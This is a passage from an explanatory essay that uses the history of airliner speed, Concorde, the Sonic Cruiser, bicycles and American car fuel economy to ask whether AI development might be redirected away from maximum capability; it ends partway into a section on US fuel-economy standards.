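# Why technologies are steered away from maximum capability, and what aircraft, cars and other cases suggest about AI

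## What it means to redirect a technology

Engineers can improve a technology for decades without making it better at what people first built it to do. Passenger aircraft are the usual example. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 525 knots (972 km/h). By 2009, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, airliners had specified cruising speeds of about 480 to 510 knots, which is 3 to 9 per cent slower. Faster flight was possible, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, but most airlines cared more about fuel than speed.

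People now ask whether artificial intelligence could also be steered away from maximum capability. An AI model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of data, instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Its capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can do, and its inference cost is the cost of running the trained model on a task.

Much of the worry and enthusiasm about AI rests on the assumption that developers will keep pursuing greater capability for as long as they can. Someone extrapolating from the aircraft of the 1950s might have assumed the same about speed. If AI developers instead put most of their effort into making models cheaper or more dependable at roughly the same level of capability, governments and employers would need to prepare for a different future. However, AI may differ from aircraft in ways that make the comparison a poor guide.

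### Capability, attributes and the trade-off curve

A technology's *capability* is how well it does the main thing people build it for, such as how fast an aircraft flies. Capability is one of many *attributes*, which are the properties of a product that buyers or regulators care about. In *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development*, Cimoli and Dosi (1995) describe an aeroplane by its production costs and by technical features such as take-off weight, speed and range. Passengers would also care about the fare, the noise and the chance of a crash.

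Whether a technology seems to have kept improving can depend on which attribute is treated as its capability. *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, a study by Rosenberg and Thompson for NASA, defines an aircraft's productivity as its speed multiplied by its passenger capacity, so an aircraft with twice the seats and the same speed is twice as productive. By that measure, airliners improved enough for the operating cost per passenger-mile to fall with each successive aircraft. The 707 puzzle arises only when capability is judged by speed alone, as most people judge it when they wonder why flights take as long as they did a generation ago.

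Attributes compete with one another. With the knowledge and money available at a given time, engineers can build a fast aircraft or a frugal one, and beyond some point they can add speed only by burning more fuel. The best combinations they can build at a given cost form the *trade-off curve*. Here is an invented one, for aircraft that all cost the same to build:

| Cruising speed (knots) | Fuel per passenger-mile, old knowledge | Fuel per passenger-mile, new knowledge |
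|---|---|---|
| 480 | 80 | 40 |
| 500 | 90 | 45 |
| 530 | 120 | 60 |
| 550 | 180 | 90 |

Suppose the curve shows the least fuel an aircraft can burn at each speed with current technology, and an airline flies an aircraft on that curve that burns 90 units at 500 knots. A design that burned 100 units at the same speed would lie inside the curve, and no sensible airline would buy it. A design that burned 60 would lie outside, and nobody yet knows how to build one. Then research halves the fuel burned at every speed, which moves the whole curve outward. The airline must still choose which aircraft to order next. It could use the entire gain for speed and fly at 550 knots on the same 90 units, or stay at 500 knots and burn 45. It could also slow to 480 knots and burn 40. Its aircraft would then be slower than before even though engineers knew more, so speed alone would be a misleading measure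 of progress.

Different users can also choose different points on the curve. A turboprop engine drives a propeller, while the turbofan on a large jet drives an enclosed fan. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015) describes turboprops as typically slower and noisier but much more fuel-efficient. Turbofans came to dominate long routes, and airlines preferred turboprops on short ones, where passengers were unlikely to notice the lost speed. AI developers can face a similar trade-off when they make a model safer. Researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the lost capability, or the extra cost and delay, that results.

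The invented table is simplified in that research cuts fuel use by the same proportion at every speed. In practice, researchers work toward particular goals. If airlines want aircraft that use less fuel, engine makers will work on more efficient engines, and fuel use will fall by a larger proportion at low speeds than at high speeds. Past choices between speed and fuel economy therefore affect the later trade-off between them.

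### Redirection, restraint and stall

A technology's capability can level off for several reasons. *Redirection* means that technical progress continues but goes mainly into attributes other than capability. *Restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a technology that looks feasible and valuable. A *stall* occurs when progress on an attribute stops because the next step is physically impossible or costs more than anyone will pay.

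To show that a technology was redirected, one has to measure its other attributes over the years when a capability such as speed stopped improving. If fuel use, price or accident rates kept improving in those years, and firms kept paying for development, then progress shifted to those attributes. If every attribute stopped improving together, the technology was not redirected.

To find out why a technology has stalled, it helps to look at users who still want more capability and can pay for it, such as air forces or racing teams. If they get no further either, the obstacle is probably physical. Propellers have such a limit because, as Spinardi and Slayton explain, at high speeds their tips move close to the speed of sound and generate shock waves, which increase drag. Jets allowed aircraft to go faster. When cost causes the stall, the technology works but loses money. Concorde shows that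 carrying passengers faster than sound was physically possible, but not that enough of them would have paid the full price.

When a technology is deliberately held back, there is usually a law, a treaty or an announced decision restricting it, and somebody who would go ahead if the rule allowed it. The clearest evidence of restraint is that work resumes when the decision lapses. A company's own account is weaker evidence, because a company that cannot make a product work may prefer to say that it chose not to sell it.

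The terms overlap, because redirection describes where progress went, while restraint and stall are two possible reasons it went there. Another is that buyers preferred something else. Some cases are also hard to classify. In the middle of the twentieth century, the British manufacturer Handley Page proposed an airliner that was all wing, with a system to smooth the airflow and so reduce drag, and claimed that it would halve operating costs. Spinardi and Slayton note that nearly fifty years later, an authoritative study still named this combination as the best aerodynamic hope for reducing aviation's effect on the climate. They argue that manufacturers held back because of the risk. Boeing's 787 cost around $16 billion to develop, against about $1 billion for the Toyota Prius, and a radical airliner that failed could also kill hundreds of people. Under the definitions above, this case is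 closest to a stall, provided that "cost" includes a risk no manufacturer will take. Even when airliner makers pursued fuel economy, they did so in less radical ways.

An *externality* is a harm that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product that causes it. For example, an aircraft flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, and most of them are not the airline's customers. Since they take no part in the sale, they have to act through their governments, and many countries responded by banning supersonic flight over their land.

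A government can write such a rule as a *performance standard*, which sets the result a maker must reach and leaves the method to the maker. A limit on how loud the boom may be at ground level would qualify, but a ban on supersonic speed does not, because it applies even if nobody can hear the boom. The difference affects what engineers find worth inventing. In 2009, the MIT School of Engineering reported that several companies were developing supersonic business jets with new shapes that might reduce or eliminate the noise. A loudness limit would reward that work by letting a quiet enough jet cross the country at supersonic speed, which an outright ban forbids.

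### Who decides what counts as improvement

Economists who study innovation have long noticed that research in a field tends to keep to one direction. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, compared engineers to scientists as the historian Thomas Kuhn had described them. People in a field share a paradigm, which is a common view of which problems matter and how to solve them. A *technological trajectory* is the direction of advance that follows from that paradigm. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had already written in 1977 of "natural trajectories", such as the long shift in many industries from human and animal effort to machinery.

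Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, give the main argument for taking trajectories seriously. Researchers who plot the data find that designs cluster and then improve along fairly steady paths. If engineers could recombine attributes at will, one would expect differences in buyers' tastes and in prices between countries to produce designs of every sort, with more variety over time. Aircraft follow two paths, one civilian and one military, each with regular improvement in the trade-offs between power, weight, speed and range. A new paradigm can change which attributes engineers work on. Designers of electronic valves worried about heat loss and vacuum quality, but once solid-state components arrived, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation far more.

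The strict version of the theory leaves buyers very little influence over a technology's direction. Cimoli and Dosi hold that each body of knowledge shapes the rate and direction of technical change regardless of what the market rewards. They also concede that lasting shocks to prices or demand can affect which of several paradigms spreads and where engineers search for new ones. The aircraft evidence suggests that demand deserves a large role in the theory. Designers of airliners and fighters draw on much the same aeronautics, and the most obvious difference between them is who pays for their work.

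Pinch and Bijker (1984) argue in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that a problem with a machine exists only when some social group regards it as a problem, so calling a machine "better" means little without saying for whom. Klein and Kleinman conclude from this in *The Social Construction of Technology* that several designs are always possible and that, whichever one prevails, the outcome could have been different.

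Their example is the bicycle. On the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals moved the machine forward by one circumference of the wheel. At one turn a second, a 42-inch wheel gives about 12 km/h and a 56-inch wheel about 16 km/h. Riders who wanted speed therefore wanted bigger wheels, and makers supplied them up to the largest size a rider's legs were long enough to pedal. These riders were mostly athletic young men with money, who cycled for sport.

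For women and older men, a higher front wheel made a bicycle worse. Riders sat almost directly above the wheel's centre, and a brick or large stone in the road could pitch them over the handlebars. These groups' objections led designers to lower the front wheel and move the saddle back, in machines such as Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879. Pinch and Bijker date the invention of the safety bicycle to the whole period from 1879 to 1898. By the end of that period, the name meant a low-wheeled machine with a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. Some makers just advertised their high-wheeled bicycles as safe. One advertisement promised "almost absolute safety" on such a machine, although engineers knew its forward riding position was hazardous.

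The air tyre made the safer bicycle faster as well, so this is not simply a story of safety beating speed. Dunlop and other promoters offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, which was severe on small-wheeled bicycles. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not think they had a vibration problem. Most engineers thought the tyre a monstrosity, and some expected it to make low bicycles slip sideways even more than they already did. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle, and it outpaced every rival. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low machines on air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. In the terms used above, the curve had moved outward far enough that riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety, partly because of work meant to improve comfort.

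The racers had a particular reason to switch together because they were in a *rivalry*, a situation in which a user gains from capability mainly by having more of it than competitors do. Racers could not ignore a slightly faster tyre once their opponents had it, although commuters could.

Pinch and Bijker admit that a track is an odd place to test a bicycle for ordinary roads, and that speed was not the natural measure of a good one. Their account fits the years of argument over the bicycle's design better than the years afterwards. Once the safety bicycle had a standard form, people took the frame and the chain for granted, which is close to what Dosi means by a paradigm. The account also explains little about why some groups count for more than others. Racers, for example, were a small part of the cycling public, yet their results won the public over to a tyre it had laughed at. *The Social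 Construction of Mountain Bikes* contains a related objection, that the theory leaves its social groups underdeveloped and keeps them apart from the wider society around them.

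## Why airliners stopped getting faster

Airlines have the most say in what counts as a better airliner, and extra speed pays them only when the time saved is worth more than the extra fuel burned. For early jets it easily was, because flying faster took little or no extra fuel. Fuel use rises abruptly near the speed of sound, and most airliners since then have cruised just below the speed where that rise begins.

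### What speed costs

In level flight, an aircraft's wings must produce lift equal to its weight, and its engines must produce thrust equal to its drag, the resistance of the air. The thrust it needs is therefore its weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag, written L/D. At an L/D of 18, an aircraft that weighs 180 tonnes needs 10 tonnes of thrust.

At a fixed altitude, a fast aircraft meets more drag the faster it goes. But a jet can climb into thinner air, where the same wing produces the same lift and the same drag at a higher speed. *Optimum Cruise Performance of Subsonic Transport Aircraft* (Torenbeek, 1998) analyses an idealised jet engine that always burns the same amount of fuel per hour for each unit of thrust. It finds that, at moderate speeds, an aircraft with such engines travels farther per kilogram of fuel the faster and higher it flies.

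This gain runs out near the speed of sound. An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so at Mach 0.8 some of it is moving faster than sound. It then slows down through a shock wave, which wastes energy and disturbs the flow behind it. In Torenbeek's example aircraft, drag starts to rise gradually at about Mach 0.65 and rises steeply above about Mach 0.80. With the idealised engine, the aircraft gets the most miles from its fuel at Mach 0.795, where its L/D is 17.6, only 4 per cent below its best at any speed. Above Mach 0.795, the added drag outweighs the benefit of flying faster.

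Designers can delay the rise in drag to higher speeds by sweeping the wings back, because shock waves depend mainly on the part of the airflow that meets the wing's front edge at right angles. A slower aircraft needs less sweep, so its wing can be smaller, lighter and cheaper. MIT School of Engineering gives this as a second reason, after fuel, for makers to favour lower speeds. The 707's wings were swept back 35 degrees, and those of the later Boeing 777 are swept back 31.6 degrees.

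Changes in engines lowered the best speed further. A jet engine throws air backwards, and it wastes energy if that air is still moving fast after the aircraft has passed. If V is the aircraft's speed and Vj is the speed of the exhaust leaving the engine, the useful share of the energy is 2 ÷ (1 + Vj/V). For an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second with an exhaust speed of 500 metres per second, the useful share is 67 per cent. A high-bypass engine has a large fan that sends most of the air around the engine's core, so it moves more air and accelerates it less. If this lowers the exhaust speed to 350 metres per second, the useful share rises to 83 per cent.

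Suppose both aircraft fly 10 per cent faster. In the older engine the exhaust speed stays about the same, and the useful share rises from 67 to 71 per cent. In the high-bypass engine the exhaust speed rises by about as many knots as the aircraft's speed, and the useful share rises only from 83 to 85 per cent. The newer engine burns less fuel at either speed, but the airline has less reason to fly fast with it. When Torenbeek replaces the idealised engine with a realistic high-bypass one, the most economical speed falls by about Mach 0.03, or 17 knots at cruising altitude. That is similar to the gap between the 707 and the faster airliners of 2009.

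### Where Concorde's fuel went

The Breguet range equation shows how speed, drag and engine performance together determine how far an aircraft can fly:

Range = (V × L/D ÷ c) × ln(W₁ ÷ W₂)

Here V is the cruising speed, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and c is the specific fuel consumption, which is the weight of fuel the engine burns per hour for each unit of thrust. W₁ and W₂ are the aircraft's weights at the start and end of the cruise, and ln is the natural logarithm.

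*Breguet Range Equation* (Radovitzky) derives the formula from the balance of forces. The thrust needed is the weight divided by L/D. Multiplying that thrust by c gives the fuel burned per hour, and dividing the result by V gives the fuel burned per mile. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each mile takes slightly less fuel than the one before, and adding up the miles produces the logarithm.

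The table below compares Concorde with a modern widebody, a large airliner with two aisles, whose figures are drawn from more than one aircraft. *The Supersonic Conundrum* gives a lift-to-drag ratio of 19 for the Airbus A380, which is used for the widebody. Concorde's ratio of 7.5 and its mid-cruise weight of about 300,000 lb come from a calculation by dixi188 and CliveL (2011), two contributors to a pilots' forum. The engine figures come from Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner* (2018), and Heritage Concorde lists almost the same value for Concorde. The widebody's weight is that of an Airbus A330 halfway through a 4,000-mile flight, calculated from Airbus' *Getting to grips with the cost index* (1998). Seat numbers are round figures, 300 for the widebody and 100 for Concorde, and all miles are nautical.

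| | Modern widebody | Concorde | Concorde ÷ widebody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed (knots) | 490 | 1,150 | 2.3 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 19 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| Fuel per hour per lb of thrust (lb) | 0.55 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Fuel per mile per 1,000 lb of aircraft (lb) | 0.059 | 0.139 | 2.4 |
| Aircraft weight per seat (lb) | 1,230 | 3,000 | 2.4 |
| Fuel per seat per mile (lb) | 0.073 | 0.42 | 5.7 |

Concorde's high fuel use per seat came mainly from drag and weight. It needed two and a half times as much thrust as the widebody for each pound of aircraft, and it weighed nearly two and a half times as much per seat. Its engines burned 2.2 times as much fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, but the aircraft covered 2.3 times the distance in that hour, so fuel use per mile for each pound of thrust was about the same.

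Much of the extra weight was fuel, which made up more than half of a fully loaded Concorde's weight at take-off. An aircraft that burns more fuel per mile must carry more, and it burns some of that fuel to carry the rest. With the values in the table, the Breguet equation implies that a 3,000-mile cruise, roughly the distance from London to New York, burns fuel equal to about 34 per cent of Concorde's starting weight and 16 per cent of the widebody's. Passengers and cargo could make up at most about 7 per cent of Concorde's maximum take-off weight. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* describes London to New York as close to the limit of Concorde's range, and flights from Washington had to carry fewer passengers.

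The ratio of 5.7 is approximate. The forum calculation, which assumes slightly better engines, puts Concorde's fuel burn at 40,000 lb an hour, about four times as much per seat-mile as Airbus' trip figures imply for an A330. The A330 also benefits from engines designed decades later.

A modest supersonic speed would not have solved the problem. According to *The Supersonic Conundrum*, Concorde needed about the same thrust at Mach 1.2 as at Mach 2, so at the lower speed it would have burned a similar amount of fuel per hour while covering much less distance. Newer engines help less than one might expect, because airport noise rules now exclude the narrow, fast exhaust that suited Concorde. Leeham News estimates that the Affinity, an engine General Electric designed for Mach 1.4, would burn about 50 per cent more fuel per pound of thrust at that speed than the airliner engine it is based on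 burns at Mach 0.78.

Britain and France signed a treaty in 1962 to build Concorde, and expected the programme to cost £70 million. By 1976 it had cost at least £1.5 billion, partly because of inflation. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes, and only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. By the time scheduled flights began, the 1973 oil crisis had raised fuel prices, and bans on supersonic flight over land had left few routes where Concorde could use its speed.

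Concorde made money on the busiest Atlantic routes, so some passengers would pay a great deal to save more than three hours. But the British and French governments had paid to develop the aircraft, and fares never had to recover that cost. British Aerospace and Aérospatiale, the successors to Concorde's builders, later worked on a replacement that would also fly at about Mach 2, but the project seems to have stalled in the early 2000s.

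### How an airline chooses its cruising speed

Once an airline owns an aircraft, it can still choose how fast to fly it. Each extra minute in the air costs money for crew and maintenance, and sometimes for leasing. Let t be that cost per minute, p the price of a kilogram of fuel, V the speed in miles per minute, and b(V) the fuel burned per mile at that speed. The cost of each mile that depends on speed is then:

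t/V + p × b(V)

Dividing by the fuel price p gives (t/p)/V + b(V), which has its minimum at the same speed. The ratio t/p is the *cost index*. It is the number of kilograms of fuel that have the same value as one minute. If b′(V) is the extra fuel burned per mile for each unit of additional speed, the cheapest speed is the one at which:

b′(V) × V² = t/p

The left-hand side is the extra fuel needed to save one more minute. The airline should therefore speed up until that fuel costs as much as the minute is worth. In practice, the crew enters the cost index into the flight computer, which calculates the speed.

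Airbus published tables of the time saved and the extra fuel burned at different settings. The table below is based on its figures for an A340 flying 3,000 miles, which takes about six and a half hours. The costs are calculated at two fuel prices, with time valued at $25 a minute, a figure from Airbus's examples. They are shown as changes from a setting of zero, which uses the least fuel.

| Cost index (kg/min) | Minutes saved | Extra fuel (kg) | Cost change, fuel at $0.25/kg | Cost change, fuel at $0.50/kg |
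|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 11 | 140 | −$240 | **−$205** |
| 80 | 17 | 480 | −$305 | −$185 |
| 100 | 19 | 670 | **−$308** | −$140 |
| 150 | 23 | 1,110 | −$298 | −$20 |
| 200 | 26 | 1,810 | −$198 | +$255 |

When fuel costs 25 cents, a minute of flight time costs as much as 100 kg of fuel, and the cheapest setting in the table is 100. At 50 cents, a minute costs as much as 50 kg, and the cheapest setting is 50. An airline that switches from 100 to 50 when the fuel price doubles lengthens the flight by eight minutes and saves 530 kg of fuel. At 25 cents, the costs at settings of 80, 100 and 150 are within about $10 of one another, so an airline loses little by choosing a slightly wrong speed.

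Airlines do not always make this calculation. Airbus describes some that chose a cost index to keep to their timetable, and others that copied it from a different aircraft. *Fuel Conservation Strategies* (Roberson, 2007), a Boeing article, reports that one airline used a cost index of 45 on its 737-700s when the best value was 12. Correcting it would add three minutes to a 1,000-mile trip and save the airline $1.8 million to $2 million a year.

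Airlines can change the speed of an existing aircraft only slightly in response to fuel prices. Roberson's figures for a typical Boeing 757 flight give a speed of Mach 0.778 at the setting that uses the least fuel and Mach 0.847 at the fastest, a difference of 9 per cent. Airlines would need aircraft with different wings and engines to save fuel by flying much slower than that.

*Five Years to Chart a New Future for Aviation*, by Miller, Whittington and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2024), includes slower flight among its steps towards aviation with no net carbon emissions. Frost (2024) reports the group's estimate that flying about 15 per cent slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7 per cent and add up to 50 minutes to an Atlantic crossing. Miller told SimpliFlying, an aviation consultancy, that this would mean cruising at about Mach 0.72.

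The fuel saving looks small beside the cost of the lost time. Using the A330 figures above, a 3,000-mile flight burns about 34 tonnes of fuel, so a 5 to 7 per cent saving is 1.7 to 2.4 tonnes. The extra fifty minutes, at $25 a minute, would cost $1,250. For the airline to break even, fuel would have to cost about 52 to 73 cents a kilogram, two to three times the price that Airbus assumed in 1998. This rough calculation leaves out any saving from a cheaper aircraft, and time costs have risen since 1998. But it suggests why airliners slowed by a few per cent after the 707 and then stayed at about the same speed.

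An airline that slowed down alone might also get fewer trips out of its aircraft, and many holidaymakers would choose a faster competitor (Robson, 2025, *Why your flight could take longer in the future*). A chapter in the environmental report of ICAO (2025), the United Nations civil aviation agency, lists slower flight among several measures that people often overlook because they require changes across the whole industry.

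### Boeing's choice between speed and economy

The calculations so far leave out the higher fares airlines might charge for a faster flight. In 2001 and 2002 Boeing came close to asking airlines directly whether those fares would make a faster aircraft worthwhile, by offering them two aircraft that used much the same new technology in different ways.

Boeing unveiled the Sonic Cruiser on 29 March 2001. It would have carried about 250 passengers at Mach 0.95 to 0.98, just below the speed of sound. Flight International puts this at 15 to 20 per cent faster than a Boeing 777. Boeing's engineers measured the benefits of the faster design against a conventional one, which later became an alternative known as the Super Efficient Airplane. Boeing applied the same advanced structures and systems to both, according to Norris, who reported on the projects at the time. As the physics would suggest,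 their engines differed. In the conventional design, ten times as much air would have passed around the engine's core as through it, compared with six times in the Sonic Cruiser.

Early projections suggested that the Super Efficient would burn about 10 per cent less fuel than the Sonic Cruiser, and 17 to 20 per cent less per passenger than the existing 767-300. If those figures are comparable, the Sonic Cruiser would also have used less fuel than the 767. New technology had improved the trade-off between speed and fuel economy, and airlines could use most of the gain for speed or all of it for economy. The projections also fit the Cambridge estimate. Slowing from the Sonic Cruiser's speed to about Mach 0.85 saves around 10 per cent of the fuel, but slowing by a further 15 per cent saves only 5 to 7 per cent, because the aircraft is already below the speeds at which drag rises most steeply.

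At first, many airlines preferred speed. When Boeing asked airline executives to choose between the Sonic Cruiser and an enlarged 747, they chose the Sonic Cruiser. In May 2001 Richard Branson, the head of Virgin Atlantic, said he expected to order between three and six. Boeing argued that a faster aircraft could make more trips, and an account from Stanford University gives the example of cutting five hours from a return journey between London and Singapore. But Emirates and some other airlines were already worried about fuel use and disruption to their schedules, and Boeing's rival Airbus claimed that the Sonic Cruiser would burn 40 per cent more fuel than existing airliners.

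After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, air travel collapsed. Stanford University puts the airlines' losses at $13 billion in 2001 and $11.3 billion in 2002. Boeing continued with the Sonic Cruiser, but during 2002 British Airways and other airlines began to argue for efficiency over speed. At a meeting that October, according to Norris, none of the airlines in Boeing's group rated the aircraft's cruising speed highly. Boeing dropped the project in December and instead developed the conventional aircraft, first called the 7E7 and later the 787, promising operating costs 15 to 20 per cent lower than those of existing jets.

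This is the closest thing to a controlled test of how much airlines valued speed, since the manufacturer and most of the technology were the same. But the airlines were comparing proposed aircraft that had not been built, and they made their final choice during the worst slump the industry had known. A company close to bankruptcy will prefer a sure saving on fuel to the possibility of higher fares. Business travellers were the passengers most likely to pay for a faster flight, and The Seattle Times' *Boeing to scrap Sonic Cruiser in shift from faster to cheaper* reports that they had been flying less and paying lower fares since the dot-com crash, which began before the attacks.

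The slump seems to have been only part of the explanation. Airlines had shown their enthusiasm in early 2001 without spending anything, and Boeing was asking them to compare the Sonic Cruiser with a larger 747. They had not yet had to choose between speed and a much cheaper aircraft of the same size. Doubts about fuel and schedules also came before the attacks. Fuel was cheap in 2001 and 2002 by later standards, which should have favoured the faster aircraft.

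Neither Boeing nor Airbus has launched an airliner that cruises near Mach 0.98, even after airlines recovered, which also suggests that the slump was not the whole reason. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because fuel became more expensive and Boeing had already committed its money to the 787. *The Seattle Times* put the cost of developing a new model at $10 billion or more, so a manufacturer could not easily offer both. The slump probably hastened the decision and made it more one-sided. A smaller group of airlines might have bought the Sonic Cruiser in a better year, but probably not enough of them to pay for it.

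### Fuel use after speeds levelled off

Airliners kept becoming more fuel-efficient for decades after they stopped getting faster. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, measured the improvement for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They collected records of about 46,000 jets delivered between 1960 and 2024, matched most of them to computer models of their designs, and simulated each design at nine combinations of load and distance. They then calculated the average fuel burned to carry one tonne for one kilometre, giving more weight to designs that sold well. They treat results from before 1970 with caution because their models cover too few of the aircraft from that period.

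On this measure, the average new aircraft of 2024 burned 43 per cent less fuel than that of 1970. Every simulated aircraft flies close to its most economical speed and has a standard seating density for its class. The improvement therefore reflects better designs and changes in which designs airlines bought, not savings from flying the same aircraft more slowly or putting in more seats.

Fuel use fell quickly in the 1980s, when the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A320 entered service, but hardly changed from 1990 to 2005, while manufacturers went on building older types. It fell again after 2010 with the arrival of the 787, the Airbus A350 and older designs with new engines. This pattern broadly fits changes in fuel costs. According to Airbus, fuel made up as much as 45 per cent of some airlines' costs after prices surged in the 1970s, but its share had fallen to about 20 per cent by 1998.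 Aircraft take years to design, so a change in fuel prices should take a long time to affect new deliveries.

Some of the progress also went into range. The Airbus A321XLR is a small airliner that carries extra fuel and has a stronger structure so that it can fly long routes. Hameed and Rutherford find that this makes it less efficient than other recent models. Longer range can shorten a journey even if the aircraft flies no faster, because passengers don't have to stop on the way.

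The fuel use of new aircraft has barely improved since 2020. Between 2020 and 2024 it rose by 0.4 per cent a year on the main measure and fell by 0.4 per cent a year on the one regulators use, which depends less on the mix of aircraft sizes. The pandemic disrupted deliveries, but the longer-lasting cause is a shortage of new designs. Only four new types entered service from 2020 to 2024, compared with 17 in the previous five years and 32 in the late 1990s. Boeing plans no new type beyond the 777X until the mid-2030s, and Airbus does not expect to certify a successor to its A320neo family until after 2035. The decades before 2020 fit the definition of redirection well, because speed had levelled off while fuel economy improved. Since then neither has improved much, which looks more like a stall caused by the cost and risk of developing a new aircraft.

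Regulation can explain little of the 43 per cent. ICAO agreed the world's first fuel-efficiency standard for aircraft only in 2016. It is a performance standard whose limit depends on maximum take-off weight. It has applied to new designs since 2020 and will cover every new airliner from 2028. By 2024 the average new aircraft was already 8 per cent better than the 2028 limit, and only about 5 per cent of the passenger aircraft delivered that year failed to meet it. Manufacturers may have made some improvements because they expected the rule, but most of the progress came long before it. Hameed and Rutherford conclude that the standard is about a decade behind the best available technology.

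Market demand led manufacturers to improve fuel economy without a rule, but only when they expected a new design to repay its development cost. Each new generation of aircraft has typically burned about 15 per cent less fuel than the one it replaced, so postponing the next generation also postpones the saving. Hameed and Rutherford want ICAO to tighten the limit for all newly built aircraft by about 15 per cent, so that manufacturers could not keep selling their present models. They warn against relying on a strict limit that covers only new designs, because a manufacturer that could not meet it might cancel the new aircraft and keep building the old one, which burns more fuel.

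## How carmakers divided progress between power and fuel economy

Unlike airlines, which faced much the same choice, American car buyers mostly chose power over fuel economy. Between 1980 and 2006, engineers learned to get far more out of a gallon of petrol, but buyers took most of the improvement as heavier and more powerful vehicles. New vehicles travelled only slightly farther on a gallon as a result.

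A car's capability is harder to define than an airliner's. Engine power is the nearest equivalent to an aircraft's speed, because it determines how quickly a car accelerates and how much it can pull. Top speed matters less, since speed limits stop most drivers from using it. Weight is an ambiguous measure, because a heavier car may be roomier, which many buyers would count as capability, or it may just carry more comfort and safety equipment.

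### Where the progress went

Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, estimated how much of the progress went into each attribute. Knittel, an economist at MIT, collected the fuel economy, weight, horsepower and torque of nearly every car and light truck on sale in the United States from 1980 to 2006, about 27,000 records in all. Torque is the engine's twisting force, which matters most for towing. He then fitted this equation, separately for cars and for light trucks:

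ln(mpg) = T + a × ln(weight) + b × ln(horsepower) + c × ln(torque) + other features

Here mpg is miles per gallon, and the other features include a manual gearbox or a diesel engine. T is the *year effect*, which can differ from year to year. Because the equation uses logarithms, a, b and c describe percentage changes. For cars, 10 per cent less weight goes with about 4 per cent more miles per gallon, and 10 per cent less horsepower with about 2.7 per cent more.

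The year effect, T, measures the improvement in fuel economy that remains after allowing for weight and power. If a 1980 car and a 2006 car have the same weight, horsepower and torque, the change in T shows how much farther the newer one goes on a gallon. The trade-off curve's slope depends on a, b and c, and its position depends on T. The curve moved outward because of changes such as fuel injection replacing carburettors, more valves per cylinder and more gears.

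By 2006 the gain came to nearly 60 per cent for both cars and light trucks, but the fuel economy of new vehicles had risen by only 15 per cent. Their average weight had risen by 26 per cent and their horsepower by 107 per cent, according to MIT News' *The case of the missing gas mileage*. Knittel's estimates for cars show roughly how much those increases reduced fuel economy. The increases are too large to simply multiply by his estimates, so the table uses the estimates as exponents.

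| Change, 1980 to 2006 | Multiplies fuel economy by | Fuel economy (1980 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Better technology | 1.60 | 160 |
| 26% more weight | 1.26^−0.42 = 0.91 | 145 |
| 107% more horsepower | 2.07^−0.27 = 0.82 | 119 |

The calculation leaves a fuel economy gain of 19 per cent, close to the 15 per cent that Knittel reports. Extra horsepower used up about twice as much of the progress as extra weight did. If the gains are measured in logarithms, so that the parts add up, only about 30 per cent of the progress went into fuel economy.

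If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, the average new vehicle of 2006 would have travelled about 37 miles on a gallon instead of 27. Someone driving 12,000 miles a year would have saved about 120 gallons, or $360 at $3 a gallon. Many people would give up that saving for a faster, roomier car, and the price of petrol, adjusted for inflation, fell by 30 per cent between 1980 and 2004.

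The worked example is rough. It applies the estimates for cars to all new vehicles, although light trucks made up about half of sales by 2004, and a truck's fuel economy depends more on torque than on horsepower. Knittel's "nearly 60 per cent" is also a little low. An exact conversion of his year effects for cars gives 62 to 69 per cent, which would leave a gain of 21 to 26 per cent. The observed figure also depends on the measure of fuel economy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) estimates that fuel economy in real driving rose only from 19.2 to 20.1 mpg between 1980 and 2006, but its method gives somewhat higher figures for cars of the 1980s than it would for the same cars today.

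Knittel's data show that lighter cars went farther on a gallon, but he cautions that the lower weight may not be the cause. Lighter cars may differ from heavy ones in other ways, so making a particular model lighter might not have the same effect. If the relationships in his data are only correlations, they describe what happens when buyers switch between existing models.

He also could not see how much manufacturers spent on fuel-saving parts. If they spent more on each car every year, part of the apparent progress would come from the extra spending. To check, he added each car's price to the equation, since costlier technology should raise the price. The year effect for 2006 barely changed, falling from 0.511 to 0.500.

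Other estimates of the gain are lower. Knittel's 2009 version of the paper put it at nearly 50 per cent. An engineering study by Nicholas Lutsey and Daniel Sperling calculated that keeping size, weight and acceleration unchanged would have added 12 per cent to fuel economy between 1987 and 2004, whereas Knittel's figures imply 22 per cent. Knittel suspects that imprecise measures of engine efficiency and drag lowered their result. It is therefore uncertain how much fuel economy buyers gave up for other things, but all of these estimates imply that it was a lot.

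### Standards, fuel prices and tastes

American buyers were not entirely free to choose between power and fuel economy, because federal law limited how much fuel new cars could use. Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after an oil crisis, when cars averaged about 13 mpg. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must set them at the "maximum feasible" level. To do so, it must weigh the available technology, the cost, the effect of other vehicle rules and the need to save energy (*California leads lawsuit challenging Trump’s rollback of fuel economy rules*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

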